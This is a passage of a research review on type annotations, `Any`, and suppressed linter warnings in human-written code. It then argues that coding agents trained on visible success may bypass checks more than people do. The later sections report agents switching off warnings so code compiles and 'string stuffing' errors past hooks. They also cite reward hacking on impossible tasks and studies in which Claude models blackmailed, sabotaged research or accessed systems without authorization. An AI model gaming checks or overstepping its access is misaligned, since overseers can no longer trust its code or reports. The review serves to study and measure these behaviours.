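Once a library has types, it usually keeps them. Asare and Nadi followed 5,014 libraries over at least four releases each:

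| Change in coverage | Share of libraries |
|---|---|
| Roughly constant | 60% |
| Grew | 18% |
| Fell gradually | 4% |
| Fell by more than 80% from its peak | 4% |
| Other or no clear pattern | 14% |

Constant coverage in a growing library means that developers are annotating new functions at about the same rate as before. Magalhães and colleagues similarly found that developers later removed only 4% of annotations. Erosion was therefore limited to a minority of libraries. However, both studies would miss erosion in which a developer replaces a precise type with `Any`, because `Any` still counts as an annotation.

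### Do annotated projects pass a type checker?

Most Python projects with type annotations apparently don't pass type checking. Rak-amnouykit and colleagues ran mypy on the 2,678 annotated projects in their sample, and only 15% passed, according to Wilson's (2022) review, *Python 3 Types in the Wild*. Di Grazia and Pradel found type errors in the code at 78% of the commits they examined.

Both figures probably exaggerate the problem, because checkers raise many false alarms. In *Towards a Large-Scale Empirical Study of Python Static Type Annotations* (Lin, Hua and colleagues, 2023), three graduate students inspected 400 error reports from 13 well-known projects and judged only 110 to be real defects. About half of the reports from mypy and Pyright were correct, but only a tenth of those from Pyre, the checker that Di Grazia and Pradel used. Most of Pyre's false alarms arose because it didn't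 recognize names imported from other files.

The researchers also chose which checkers to run. A project may fail the researchers' checker but pass the one its own developers use, or its developers may use annotations only as documentation and never run a checker. Some developers told Lin and colleagues that documentation was their main purpose. The rate at which projects fail checkers they have adopted would show how often developers ignore checks they chose, but that rate is still unclear.

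Adding annotations to a project also tends to make it look worse, because the type checker reports more errors. Di Grazia and Pradel found a correlation of 0.70 between the number of annotations and the number of type errors. They think annotations help reveal errors, which makes sense because the type checker Pyre skips functions that have no annotations.

### Why developers opt out

The best evidence on why developers use `Any` concerns types that are hard to express. Nsofor and Greenman read thousands of annotations and identified eight patterns in how developers use it. One of the most common involves dictionaries, which store values under named keys. A shop's dictionary might hold a name as text and a price as a number, but Python's ordinary dictionary type allows only one type for all the values. The 221 projects had 6,831 function signatures with `Any` as the type of a dictionary's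 values. Some of these bypasses are necessary, but others are conveniences, because Python's `TypedDict` can give each key its own type when the programmer knows the keys in advance.

In another pattern, developers had used `Any` as the return type of methods that return the object they belong to. Mypy has supported a precise type for this, `Self`, since version 1.0. An `Any` that was necessary when a developer wrote it can therefore become a convenience later, even if the code doesn't change.

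Untyped libraries are a second reason. If a library has no annotations, a checker may have to treat what it returns as `Any`, however careful the developer calling it has been. About a third of the 2,000 most popular Python packages have no annotations, according to a forum discussion cited by Asare and Nadi. In Meta's survey of Python developers (2024), one respondent complained that missing annotations in libraries hinder code analysis. These sources show that the problem exists, but not how many `Any` types it explains.

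There is less evidence about migration. Bogner and Merkel say that developers commonly use `any` when migrating code, but they don't measure how often. Respondents to a later survey by Meta (2025) found it hard to add types to old code, particularly code that relies on Python's more dynamic features.

Haste is the explanation for using dynamic types with the weakest evidence. Nsofor and Greenman found a function that always raises an error but has `Any` as its result type. The precise type, `Never`, is just as quick to write. The programmer may have been in a hurry, or may not have known that `Never` exists. Written records seldom give reasons. Asare and Nadi searched the commits and discussions of 71 libraries and found explicit reasons for adding annotations in only 15. They found even fewer reasons for removing them. In one case a type hint had caused an error, and in another the developers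 considered the hints unnecessary.

### Adding `any` during a migration

A team migrating to TypeScript can add hundreds of `any` types while making its program safer. Suppose it starts with 1,000 functions in plain JavaScript, with no type checking and no `any`. Over a year, the team moves 600 of them to TypeScript and uses `any` in 150 of those because nobody has time to work out the types. The number of functions that use `any` has risen from 0 to 150, but the number the checker covers has also risen, from 0 to as many as 450, depending on how far the `any` types spread.

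In TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, Lin and colleagues likewise found that the number of functions without annotations rose while their share fell:

| | September 2019 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Functions counted | 521 | 997 |
| With annotations | 26 (5%) | 390 (39%) |
| Without annotations | 495 | 607 |

To tell whether a team is migrating untyped code or giving up type checking it already had, a reviewer has to look at what each `any` replaced. An `any` that replaced a precise type reduces what the checker covers, while one added to untyped code loses nothing. The studies by Bogner and Merkel and by Nsofor and Greenman can't distinguish these cases because they used a single snapshot of each project.

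It also matters whether the team later replaces its temporary `any` types, but direct evidence on this is lacking. Magalhães and colleagues found that developers never changed or removed 87% of annotations after adding them. That figure covers all annotations, including correct ones that needed no change and recent ones that developers haven't had time to revisit. If the rate for `Any` is similar, most of the types meant to be temporary are never replaced.

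## Suppressed warnings: how they build up and why they are added

A suppression, like a temporary `any`, can outlast the reason for adding it. The evidence is better for suppressions than for `any`, because researchers have tracked individual suppressions from the commit that added them to the commit, if any, that removed them. Most of this evidence comes from two studies. Hu and colleagues examined suppression comments in Python projects and the warnings that students left unfixed in Java and JavaScript. *Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023) examined Java projects. The two studies differ widely on how often the suppressed warnings were wrong.

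### How common suppressions are

The 46 Python projects averaged 1.1 suppressions per 1,000 lines, but the number varied widely between projects. Fourteen had none, while one, salt, had 3,200 of the 7,357. Hu and colleagues say that suppressions tend to be proportional to the amount of code, but the correlation they report is only 0.30, so size accounts for about 9% of the variation. One project had no suppressions in 116,615 lines and another had 255 in 18,775.

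About 35% of the suppressions silenced warnings about conventions, such as how to name a variable. Another 18% were for code that catches every kind of error when it should probably catch a specific one. Warnings about possible run-time errors and bugs made up 10%, and security warnings made up 0.5%.

These are only the suppressions that developers wrote into the code. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Python Linters through a Comprehensive and Systematic Empirical Study*, looked at configuration files instead. Of 651 projects that configure Pylint, 76% switched off some warnings for the whole project. For example, 35% switched off the warning about "fixme" notes, which developers leave as reminders to fix something.

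Suppressions are rarer in the Java sample. Liargkovas and colleagues found 1,425 projects whose build files mention FindBugs or its successor SpotBugs, two tools that look for likely bugs in Java. Developers can suppress their warnings with an annotation in the code or an entry in a separate filter file. Suppressions appeared in 239 of the projects (17%), compared with 32 of the 46 Python projects (70%). The 239 include 168 projects with suppressions in filter files and 91 with annotations; 20 had both. The difference may arise partly because Hu's team chose very popular projects and Pylint checks many small matters of style. Some of the Java projects may also mention FindBugs in a build file without anyone reading its output.

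### Rising counts, unknown densities

Hu and colleagues traced the history of ten of the Python projects, and the number of suppressions generally rose. One project, buildbot, went from none to 157. Sudden changes had various causes:

| Project | Change in one commit | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| dvc | 55 added | Developers went through their warnings and silenced those they didn't fix |
| dgl | 530 to 230 | Developers deleted 199 files |
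| kedro | 290 to 105 | Developers switched to another linter |

The dvc developers added suppressions while paying more attention to their linter, and the dgl developers removed 300 suppressions without reconsidering any of them, so none of these changes is simply a gain or loss of safety.

The rising counts don't show whether the number of suppressions per line of code also rose, because the study doesn't give lines of code over the same period. In a project that starts with no suppressions, this density must rise when the first ones are added, but it may then have stayed level or fallen as the code grew. The study also included only projects with at least 30 suppressions in their newest version, which favors finding an increase because it excludes any project that had removed nearly all of its suppressions.

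The study's evidence on lifetimes has a similar weakness. More than 800 of the 2,146 suppressions the researchers followed had existed for less than 309 days, and they conclude that suppressions often remain for less than a year. But those 800 include recent suppressions that nobody had removed yet. Some suppressions in the project yapf dated from April 2015 and were still there in August 2023.

Developers seldom remove a suppression because they have fixed the underlying problem. Of 23 commits that removed suppressions, nine did so incidentally during a larger change, eight removed suppressions that had become useless, and five followed a repair. Security teams also tend to leave exceptions in place in the rules that raise alerts about possible attacks. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, counted 1,642 occasions on which maintainers added an exception and 304 on which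 they withdrew one.

### Suppressions that hide nothing

Pylint can list the warnings that each suppression hides. When Hu and colleagues ran it on the ten projects, 952 of the 1,873 suppressions (50.8%) hid no warning at all, so counting every suppression as lost coverage would roughly double the true number. About 45% hid exactly one. The table groups the useless suppressions by how much code each one covered. The last column, drawn from the projects' histories, counts suppressions that began to hide additional warnings at some point.

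| Scope | Suppressions | Useless | Cases of additional hidden warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | 104 | 38 (37%) | 34 |
| Class | 7 | 3 (43%) | 2 |
| Function | 61 | 29 (48%) | 1 |
| Block | 674 | 409 (61%) | 18 |
| Line | 1,027 | 473 (46%) | 4 |
| Total | 1,873 | 952 (51%) | 59 |

All ten projects had useless suppressions, and the share ranged from 3 of 104 in kedro to 136 of 138 in yapf. Leaving out yapf lowers the overall share only to 47%.

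Some suppressions are useless because a warning was renamed, rather than because the code was repaired. Pylint's developers changed "broad-except" to "broad-exception-caught", and several projects kept the old name in their comments, which accounts for 99 of the useless suppressions. The code in these cases may well have the same fault as before.

Few Python developers would notice this, because only 3.2% of the Pylint projects that Yang and colleagues examined explicitly enable the warning about useless suppressions. The Java Development Kit (JDK) has the same problem. In *RFR*, a message to other JDK developers, Cobbs (2025) says that unnecessary suppressions affected every area of the codebase and that people kept adding new ones after each clean-up. The clean-up of the core libraries alone touched 93 files (Cobbs, 2025, *Integrated*).

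### From three hidden warnings to 59

Hu and colleagues describe a file of tests with this comment on line 15:

```
# pylint: disable=protected-access
```

In Python, a leading underscore marks a name as internal, and the "protected-access" warning flags outside code that uses such a name. The tests used an internal function, `_get_predator_result_item`, which caused three warnings. Whoever added the comment silenced the warning for the whole file instead of just those three lines.

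Later, a developer changed how the tests look up the details of an issue. For example, `issue.open` became `issue._monorail_issue.open`. Because `_monorail_issue` also begins with an underscore, the change caused 56 more warnings between lines 279 and 1,680, and the comment on line 15 hid them all. The last row of the table shows what would have happened with three comments that each covered one line.

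| | Suppressions in the file | Warnings hidden | Warnings reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| After the change | 1 | 59 | 0 |
| After the change, with line-level comments | 3 | 3 | 56 |

The number of hidden warnings rises almost twentyfold while the suppression count stays at one. The narrower comments would have hidden far fewer warnings, but counting suppressions makes them look worse.

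The developer never saw the 56 warnings and so never decided whether to dismiss them, which is why the researchers call such cases "potentially unintended". The warnings may not have mattered much, since tests often need to inspect a program's internals, and the developer might have dismissed them all.

To find more of them, the researchers checked 1,537 suppression histories for commits that increased the number of warnings a suppression hid. They found 63 cases and discarded four in which a developer had merely split one line into several. The remaining 59 occurred in five of the ten projects. The true number is probably higher, because the method misses a new warning if an old one disappears at the same time.

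Most of the newly hidden warnings were a long way from the comment that hid them:

| Distance from the suppression | Newly hidden warnings |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 lines | 46 |
| 11 to 100 lines | 115 |
| 101 to 1,000 lines | 558 |
| More than 1,000 lines | 411 |

These add up to 1,130, although the figure in the paper's introduction is only "at least 184". Of the 1,130, 86% were more than 100 lines from the comment, too far for a developer to see it while editing. In 36 of the 59 cases, the person whose change caused the new warnings wasn't the one who had added the suppression. The average gap between the two commits was 231 days, and the longest was about four years.

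Suppressions that cover a whole file caused 34 of the 59 cases, though they make up only 6% of the suppressions in the newest versions. Suppressions for a single line can also hide later warnings. In one project, a line-level comment remained after the warning it silenced had stopped occurring. A developer then switched the surrounding code to a different library class, the warning came back, and the forgotten comment hid it. Six of the 59 cases involved suppressions that had, at some point, had no warning to suppress.

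### Developers' reasons

For the Python projects, Hu and colleagues took the reasons for suppressions from commit messages, related discussions and replies from 11 developers. Where none of these helped, they tried to infer the reason from the code. The student data came from groups of four that each built a phone app for a course. The students had to fix every useful warning and justify the rest in a report, so their "suppressions" are warnings they left unfixed.

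The researchers combined the two groups into one set of percentages, but they gave very different reasons. The table uses the paper's counts to show each group separately. A few warnings had more than one reason, so they count more than once.

| Reason | Python projects (206) | Student projects (253) |
|---|---|---|
| False positive: the warning was wrong | 31% | 38% |
| The message was misleading | 6% | 8% |
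| The tool had the wrong settings | 0% | 38% |
| The code came from a third party | 4% | 8% |
| The team preferred its own convention | 35% | Under 1% |
| High effort, low importance | 13% | 3% |
| The code was unfinished | Under 1% | 6% |
| Unknown | 11% | 0% |

Applying the recommended fix for a false positive can do harm. *CodeCureAgent* (2025), which presents an agent that repairs or suppresses warnings, gives the example of a Java field that no visible code uses. The warning tool's documentation recommends deleting the field, but a library generates code from it, so deleting it would break the program.

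Wrong settings account for 21% of the combined total, and all of those cases come from the students' JavaScript. For example, their review platform flagged any function with a complexity score above 4, although the research literature suggests a limit of about 10. Raising the limit would have removed the warnings without suppressing them. The Python teams may have had no such cases because they had already adjusted their settings.

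False positives, misleading messages and wrong settings can be grouped as faults in the tool or its setup. Together they account for 62% of the combined total but only 36% of the total for the Python projects. The students also had a reason to blame the tool, because their reports were graded and admitting that a fix was too much trouble might have lowered their marks.

### How often is the warning wrong?

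Liargkovas and colleagues randomly sampled 368 suppressions from filter files and 340 from annotations. Two of them judged the reason for each suppression by reading the warning and the code, without asking the developers.

| Judgment | Filter files | Annotations |
|---|---|---|
| **False positive** | **17 (5%)** | **15 (4%)** |
| **Technical debt** | **101 (27%)** | **116 (34%)** |
| Easy to fix | 53 | 96 |
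| Needs major rewriting | 48 | 20 |
| **Not worth acting on** | **250 (68%)** | **209 (61%)** |
| The tool made a wrong assumption | 148 | 115 |
| Test code | 25 | 55 |
| Outside the scope of the analysis | 77 | 39 |

Technical debt here means a correct warning that the developers ignored. The paper gives a total of 101 for technical debt in annotations, but its subcategories, 96 and 20, add up to 116, which also matches its figure of 34%.

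Hu and colleagues' combined figure for false positives is 34.4%, about seven times as high. The student projects don't explain the gap. Although the JavaScript parser fault described earlier accounts for 51 of the 158 false positives, the share is still 31% in the Python projects alone.

Much of it comes from how the studies define a false positive. The Java researchers use the term for a warning about a pattern that isn't in the code. If the pattern is there but the tool wrongly treats it as a problem, they call that a wrong assumption. For instance, FindBugs warns about a class that defines its own equality test without a matching hash code, a number that some data structures use to find objects. The warning is right that the hash code is missing, but the class may not need one. Hu's team uses a looser definition, which includes warnings from tools that handle a particular library incorrectly.

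Adding wrong assumptions to the Java study's false positives raises the share to 45% for filter files (165 of 368) and 38% for annotations (130 of 340), both somewhat higher than Hu's figure. This may overcorrect, because the "wrong assumption" category also includes cases where the tool was right but the fix seemed too elaborate to be worth the effort.

The reverse calculation narrows the gap less. If we remove the warnings about libraries and frameworks from Hu's false positives, 23% of the Python cases remain. Some of those might still count as "not worth acting on" in the Java study, but the published categories don't allow a closer comparison.

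The tools probably explain some of the rest. FindBugs rarely misreads code, at least according to its creators. In 2007, Ayewah, Pugh and colleagues, in *Evaluating Static Analysis Defect Warnings On Production Software*, sorted 379 of its more important warnings about the JDK:

| Judgment | Warnings |
|---|---|
| Faulty analysis | 5 (1%) |
| Could not happen, or had little effect | 160 (42%) |
| Some effect on how the program works | 176 (46%) |
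| Serious effect | 38 (10%) |

Only 1% were false positives in the narrow sense, but 44% were if we include warnings that made little or no difference. These figures cover all warnings of that type, not just the ones developers suppressed, but they rise in the same way when the definition widens. Python code often doesn't state its types, so Pylint may well make more outright mistakes than FindBugs.

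The static analysis chapter in Google's book about its engineering practices uses a still wider definition. A warning is an "effective false positive" if developers took no positive action after seeing it, even if the warning was correct and they didn't understand it. By that standard, nearly every deliberately suppressed warning is a false positive. The 5% and 34% figures therefore measure different things, and neither should be quoted without its definition.

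### Postponed work and legitimate suppression

Suppressing a false warning does no immediate harm, but suppressing a warning to postpone work leaves a known problem in the code. Hu and colleagues classify 7.4% of cases as high effort and low importance. Adding the cases of unfinished code brings postponed work to 11%, well below the 27 to 34% in the Java study.

The difference may be partly because developers and students were often explaining their own decisions, whereas the Java researchers judged other people's code. Suppressions based on preferences about conventions are also hard to classify. A linter's warning about a name is correct under the linter's rules, so a strict judge might call the suppression technical debt, while the team would say there is nothing to fix. In the Python projects, the share of postponed work is 13% if these preferences are left out and 49% if they are counted.

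The 96 annotations (28% of the sample) that hid an easily fixed problem are fairly clear examples of convenience bypasses. But neither team recorded whether the developers had a deadline or had already tried and failed to fix the code. The studies therefore show that developers postpone work by suppressing warnings, without showing that task pressure makes them do it more.

Hu and colleagues regard suppression as a well-established practice and say that developers "should not feel bad" about it. They base this on how common it is, which is weak support because bad habits can be common too. Their data on why developers suppress warnings is better support, because many of the warnings were wrong, misleading or contrary to a convention the team had chosen. Liargkovas and colleagues are more critical, and suggest that the amount of technical debt could reflect procrastination and poor code as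 well as a lack of guidance from the tools. They also describe a heavy reliance on suppression, which is hard to reconcile with their finding no suppressions in 83% of their projects.

The hidden warnings don't show that the original decisions were wrong. The developer who silenced three warnings in the test file may have had a good reason. The harm came later, because the comment covered far more code than those three warnings required and nobody narrowed it. Only 4% of the histories that Hu's team checked contained such a case.

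Even a justified suppression can harm other people, because it removes the complaint that might have led someone to fix the tool. Google once let its developers hide results from individual linters during code review. When it removed that setting, developers complained immediately. The team responsible asked what was annoying them and learned that the C++ linter had also been running on files in another language, Objective-C, and producing useless warnings. The bug had gone unfixed while developers hid the results.

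## The argument from developers to agents

The evidence so far is about people. Using it to predict what coding agents will do takes an argument with five premises:

1. People bypass some checks because fixing the code costs more than switching off the check.
2. Agents meet the same choice with different costs.
3. AI companies often train and judge agents on visible success, such as code that compiles and passes its tests.
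4. Agents learn habits from code that people wrote.
5. Agents do not bear the later cost of a hidden fault.

The first two premises don't settle whether agents bypass checks more or less often than people, since checks could be more or less of a burden for an agent. Premise 4 is a reason to expect a rate closer to the human one, and premises 3 and 5 are reasons to expect a higher one.

### Premise 1: some bypasses save effort

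Developers wrote some of the unsafe code and suppressed some of the warnings described above to save effort. Some developers deliberately weigh speed against safety. One developer whom McCormack and colleagues interviewed built three versions of a component with different amounts of unsafe code and measured their speed. The version with the most unsafe code was the fastest, but the developer chose one with a moderate amount, giving up some speed for safety.

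However, many bypasses are necessary rather than a way to save effort. Far more of the surveyed Rust developers said they knew of no safe alternative than said unsafe code was easier. If developers very rarely bypassed checks for convenience, we could predict little about agents from developers' behavior, except that agents will also sometimes use unsafe code to call C libraries.

This objection doesn't refute the premise, which covers only some of the cases in which developers bypass checks. Those cases are probably a small share of unsafe blocks, many of which exist to call code written in other languages, and a larger share of suppressions and dynamic types. The argument should therefore predict agents' use of `any` and `disable` comments better than their use of `unsafe`.

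### Premise 2: the same choice, different costs

A Haskell programmer's blog post, *LLMs Will Cheese Your Types* (2026), describes agents making this choice. Haskell's compiler can warn when a function doesn't handle every possible case. The programmer's agents often switched that warning off for a whole file so that the code would compile. They also told the linter to ignore a rule against using a function that crashes the program. In their written reasoning, they typically called the bypass "the simplest approach".

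An obvious objection is that an agent can update forty files without getting bored, so the tedious fixes that people put off should take it little effort, and so should writing safe code.

In the blog post, by contrast, agents avoided adding a field to a shared Haskell type, even though updating every place that uses the type is mechanical work that they do well. One agent's stated reason was the number of other types it would have to change. The post's author suspects that agents carried this habit over from languages like Python, where changing a shared type can break distant code without warning. An agent may also lose the reason for a strict type when its software condenses a long session to save space.

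So an agent may act as if a fix would take a lot of work even when it could make the fix easily. This is one programmer's experience, though, and the post's estimate that 99% of such bypasses are shortcuts is based on impression rather than a count. The objection is strong enough to support a rival prediction, discussed at the end of this section.

### Premise 3: training on visible success

A language model first learns to predict a huge amount of text, including code, in a stage called *pretraining*. Later, in *reinforcement learning*, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior scores well. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a setup that imitates the company's production training, with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning tasks whose results a program can verify. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic,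 which makes the Claude models, write in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that AI labs have "really started scaling" training based on outcomes.

If the automatic grader only runs the tests, a program full of `any` scores the same as one with precise types, so training gives the model no reason to prefer precise types. A grader that also runs the type checker but permits `any` may be worse. It fails code with a type error but passes the same code when `any` hides the error, so training directly rewards the bypass.

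Graders don't have to work this way. A company can count escape hatches and subtract points for new ones, which would make a bypass a visible failure. Because the premise is true of some graders but not others, a researcher can test the argument by changing only the grader.

### Premise 4: habits from human code

Kutasov and colleagues offer some indirect support for this premise. They think a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when its safety training doesn't cover a situation. In one of their tests, which gave the AI in a story a chance to sabotage research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI had a name other than Claude. The researchers think the other names partly detached the model from the character that safety training had given it. If no training covers suppressions, an agent may similarly fall back on using them as people do.

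But about four in five Rust crates contain no unsafe code, so human code is not full of bypasses. An agent that copied people exactly would bypass checks as often as they do, so Premise 4 can't by itself explain why agents would do it more often.

An agent that copies developers imperfectly could suppress checks when it shouldn't. Code includes the suppression comment but usually not the reason for it, so a model trained on that code can learn where suppressions tend to appear without learning when they are justified.

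### Can training instil the norm?

AI companies could also train agents not to bypass checks. How well this works depends on whether *alignment training*, which aims to make a model act as the company intends, carries over to situations outside the training data.

Kutasov and colleagues studied a failure much more dramatic than a suppressed warning. In fictional tests, Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime to reach a goal. The researchers further trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of text and measured how often it misbehaved.

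| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehavior in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Refusals in dilemmas much like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar refusals that also explain the ethics | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | 1% |

Training on ten thousand examples of the right behavior made little difference until the examples included reasons. Training on dilemmas like the tests also didn't improve the model's results on separate audits of its behavior. The advice set, which was much less like the tests, produced the best overall score on a broader assessment. In another experiment, combining documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, with stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

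Other evidence is less encouraging. In December, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. In August, after Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two alignment problems behind the incidents: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, but silencing a checker to finish a job looks like a mild form of the second problem.

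In OpenAI's March experiment, training a model on documents about AI behavior had almost no effect on its later work as an agent. Researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well, another on the same number about AIs behaving badly, and a third on neither. All three then went through the same reinforcement learning. The copies still differed on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, but their average scores on agent tests did not differ significantly. Those tests included coding problems with impossible requirements, such as a running time that no program could achieve, so a model could pass them only by cheating.

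The strongest evidence for the objection also comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) mixed a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction into ordinary reinforcement learning. Their model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks than one given the same amount of training without this addition. Some of these benchmarks measured *reward hacking*, getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Even a version whose trait examples came only from health conversations showed less reward hacking.

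These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used reinforcement learning differently. In the March experiment, the later reinforcement learning rewarded only ability and included no safety training. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but that stage trained the model to avoid harm. Jagadeesh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the good behavior itself. Good habits may well last only if later training keeps rewarding them. Earlier training also matters. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on identical alignment examples, and the models adopted different values depending on which documents about intended behavior they had been trained on first.

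So training can probably instil a norm against bypassing checks, but examples of not suppressing Pylint's warnings may not stop an agent from writing `any`. Kutasov and colleagues also say that they don't expect their methods to prevent reward hacking in training that encourages it, and premise 3 describes such training. None of these researchers describes testing whether a model silences type checkers or linters.

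### Telling agents not to bypass

Writing "do not suppress warnings" in an agent's instructions is much easier than retraining it. *LLMs Will Cheese Your Types* reports that agents often get around requirements the programmer stated explicitly, so its author also uses *hooks*, small programs that run after each edit and can refuse or flag forbidden changes. The author also treats the phrase "the simplest approach" in an agent's written reasoning as a warning sign. That sign may become less reliable, because Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

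A hook blocks only what its author thought of. In the blog post's example, a program has a fixed list of error types, including "unknown user", which has a text field for the name. An agent needed to report an invalid group, but instead of adding a new error type, it used "unknown user" and put "Invalid group" in the name field. The type checker accepted this because the field can hold any text, but code that handles unknown users will now receive invalid-group errors as well.

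The author calls this "string stuffing". It leaves no escape hatch to count, and a reviewer looking at the changed lines won't see the type definition that should have changed. The post shows that agents can do this, but not that banning suppressions makes it more common.

### Premise 5: who pays later

People sometimes change their habits after bypassing or skipping a check has hurt them. One developer interviewed by McCormack and colleagues had dismissed Miri, a tool that runs Rust programs and detects undefined behavior, because it couldn't handle much of the project's code. After a vulnerability was found in the project, the developer ran Miri on the tests it could handle and learned that it would have caught the bug.

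A hidden fault usually appears long after the agent's session has ended. Unless someone records the fault and adds it to the agent's instructions or training, the agent starts its next session with the same habits.

Developers who suppress warnings often escape the consequences too. In most of the Python cases where a suppression hid a new warning, the person whose change caused the warning hadn't added the suppression. People and agents therefore differ in degree, and direct measurements for agents are lacking. A company could narrow the difference by training agents on faults that surfaced months later, although such late rewards are hard to use.

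### A decision rule

The premises fit together in a simple rule, which is this reference's own model and doesn't come from any of the studies:

**Bypass if F > B + p × L**

F is the effort of fixing the code, B is the effort of bypassing the check, p is the chance of detection, and L is the penalty after detection. The rule can hold even if nobody calculates these values, since habit or training could produce the same pattern.

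The following example uses invented figures, in minutes of a developer's time. The agent's penalty includes only redoing a rejected pull request, while the developer's also includes dealing with the fault later and with annoyed colleagues.

| | Developer | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| F, cost of fixing | 20 | 4 |
| B, cost of bypassing | 1 | 0.5 |
| p, chance of detection | 20% | 20% |
| L, penalty | 120 | 5 |
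| B + p × L | 1 + 24 = 25 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 |
| Outcome | 20 < 25: fix | 4 > 1.5: bypass |

The agent's fix takes a fifth as much effort as the developer's, but the agent still bypasses the check because its penalty is 1/24 of the developer's. The agent's operator could change this by raising the penalty above 17.5 or the chance of detection above 70%.

Pressure raises F, the expected cost of fixing. Suppose the developer's fix has a 10% chance of failing, and failure means missing a deadline, at a cost of 100. F then rises from 20 to 30, which is more than the 25 for bypassing, so the developer now bypasses the check too. When a bypass is necessary, no fix exists and F is effectively infinite, so both the developer and the agent bypass the check whatever the penalty, unless they give up on the task.

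An enforced ban raises p to 100%. Bypassing then costs the agent 5.5, so it makes the fix, which costs 4. But if string stuffing costs 1 and reviewers notice it only 10% of the time, its expected cost is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the agent does that instead.

### Ten times as much code

Agents also write more code, which matters even if they bypass checks exactly as often as people. Imagine a team with one convenience bypass per 1,000 lines and reviewers who can examine 20 bypasses a month:

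| | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| New lines a month | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Bypasses per 1,000 lines | 1 | 1 |
| New bypasses a month | 10 | 100 |
| Share that reviewers can examine | 100% | 20% |

The density of bypasses hasn't changed, and there is no erosion if they cover the same amount of code as before, but 80 bypasses a month now go unexamined.

The bypass rate is also unlikely to stay constant. If reviewers catch every bypass they examine, p has fallen from 100% to 20%, and the expected time an agent loses by bypassing a check has fallen from 5.5 minutes to 1.5. The agent will now bypass the check when a fix would take between 1.5 and 5.5 minutes, as the 4-minute fix in the example would. More code with the same number of reviewers can therefore raise the bypass rate even if the agent doesn't change.

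### Predictions that could fail

The premises and the rule give four predictions about agents. Bypasses made for convenience have to be counted separately from necessary ones, because a combined total could hide a change in either kind.

| Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| 1. When only visible success counts, agents use more convenience bypasses than people do on the same tasks | Agents use as many or fewer |
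| 2. Agents use necessary bypasses at about the human rate | A clear difference on tasks that leave no checked alternative |
| 3. Pressure to finish increases agents' convenience bypasses | No change, or an equal rise in necessary ones |
| 4. An enforced ban reduces the banned bypass, and agents shift partly to routes that remain open | The banned bypass continues, or no other route becomes more common |

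Testing the first prediction requires matched tasks. If a team gives its agents all the work of converting old JavaScript to TypeScript, the agents' code will contain a lot of `any` because of the task rather than the agents.

Prediction 2 applies only to truly necessary bypasses. An agent trained on far more code than any one person has read may find safe alternatives that Rust developers missed. It would then write fewer unsafe blocks than they do, because it would avoid bypasses that only seemed necessary.

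For prediction 4, researchers should also count the tasks that an agent leaves unfinished and honestly reports as unfinished. That outcome may be what the ban's author wanted, but a study of submitted code alone would miss it.

### The rival prediction: cheap labor lowers bypassing

If an agent's labor is cheap enough, agents should bypass checks less often than people. The best support comes from formal proof, the most laborious kind of checking. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an Anthropic engineer who had Claude translate a software kit into Lean and, with a couple of short prompts, got 16 pull requests that fixed bugs.

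The decision rule allows for this. Suppose five fixes would cost a developer 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 minutes, and the other numbers stay as before:

| | Cost of the five fixes | Bypass if the fix costs more than | Checks bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 | 25 | 2 of 5 |
| Agent, a fifth of the cost | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 1.5 | 4 of 5 |
| Agent, a hundredth of the cost | 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 | 1.5 | 0 of 5 |

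The agent bypasses more checks than the developer if its labor is somewhat cheaper, but bypasses none if its labor is very cheap. The two predictions therefore depend on different assumptions about the size of the costs, and only measurement can show which is right.

The proof projects show that fixing code now takes less work. But people in these projects asked for proofs or formal models, so agents had to produce them to visibly succeed. The projects therefore don't show that agents choose to fix code when nobody has asked them to. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, add that as proofs get easier, the difficulty shifts to choosing the right specification and assumptions. An agent could still make a hard proof easy by assuming the part that is difficult to prove.

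An experiment could separate the two predictions by varying the agent's budget and the grader independently:

| Change | If cheap labor decides | If visible success decides |
|---|---|---|
| Larger budget of time and tokens, same grader | Fewer convenience bypasses | Little change |
| Same budget, but the grader penalizes new escape hatches | Little change | Fewer convenience bypasses |
| Fixes that are long but mechanical | Almost no bypasses | Bypasses continue |

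The third row is the easiest to test, and the Haskell programmer's experience there favors visible success. The tester would first have to confirm that the agent can make each fix within its budget, because otherwise a bypass might only show that the task was too hard.

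## Dynamic types and suppressions in code written by agents

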